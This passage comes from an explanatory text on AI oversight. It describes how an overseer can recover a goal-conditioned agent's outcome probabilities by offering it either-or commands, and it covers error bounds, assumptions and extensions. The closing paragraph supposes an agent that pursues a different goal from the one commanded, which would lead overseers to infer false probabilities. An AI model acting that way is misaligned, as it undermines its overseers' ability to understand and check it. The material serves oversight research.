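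### Recovering what the agent has learned about the world

An overseer may also be able to find out what an agent expects to happen by giving it commands, without looking inside its network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent reveal how likely different outcomes are in its environment.

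The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the overseer wants to know how often a step on slippery ice goes in the intended direction, and the true chance is 1/3. The overseer tells the agent, "Either move left now, and then have at most k of your next 20 tries at this step succeed, or move right now, and have more than k succeed." The agent's first move shows which result it treats as more likely. When k = 6, the chance of more than 6 successes is 52%, so a perfect agent moves right. When k = 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 66%, so it moves left. From the switch between 6 and 7 out of 20, the overseer can estimate that the step succeeds about a third of the time.

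If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For P = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.10 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, follows a deterministic policy, and can get from every state to every other.

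Another experiment tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle longer sequences, their average error fell roughly in line with 1/√n. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. So the method can work outside the conditions of the proof, at least in a very small environment.

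Cifuentes extended the proof to policies that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. He also showed that much simpler commands are enough if the policy is not random. "At most 6 successes in 20" covers 60,460 different sequences of results, but the overseer can instead offer a choice between r successes in a row and 20 failures in a row. If the true chance of success is 1/3, a perfect agent prefers 7 successes to 20 failures, but prefers 20 failures to 8 successes. These two preferences show that the chance is between 0.325 and 0.346. However, each of these runs has a probability below 1 in 2,000, so an agent could hardly learn the right preference by trial and error.

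An overseer could use the recovered probabilities to simulate a plan before allowing it, or to find situations where those probabilities are wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that the guarantee gets stronger as agents get better at long tasks, which is when oversight matters most. But they don't yet have an algorithm that works at a large scale, and the proof shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

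The guarantee does not cover the converted agents, because they accept commands to reach one observation, while the overseer's queries require sequences and either-or choices. With a single subgoal, n is 1 and the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step. A command such as "reach cell 20 eventually" lies between these cases, and neither theorem settles it. Frozen Lake also violates the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was, since falling into a hole ends the episode. Extending the proof to partial observation requires goals defined in terms of the true state, but the wrapper defines them as observations.

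An overseer with access to such an agent's network can read its value estimates for every goal and action. Comparing them with recorded attempts would show where the estimates are badly wrong about the agent's abilities.

Both methods assume that the agent is pursuing the commanded goal. If it has learned to run to the end of the level whatever the command, its first move is not evidence about the odds, and the overseer would infer false probabilities from it. Comparing those probabilities with observed frequencies could expose the mismatch, but not whether the agent had misjudged the odds or was pursuing a different goal.
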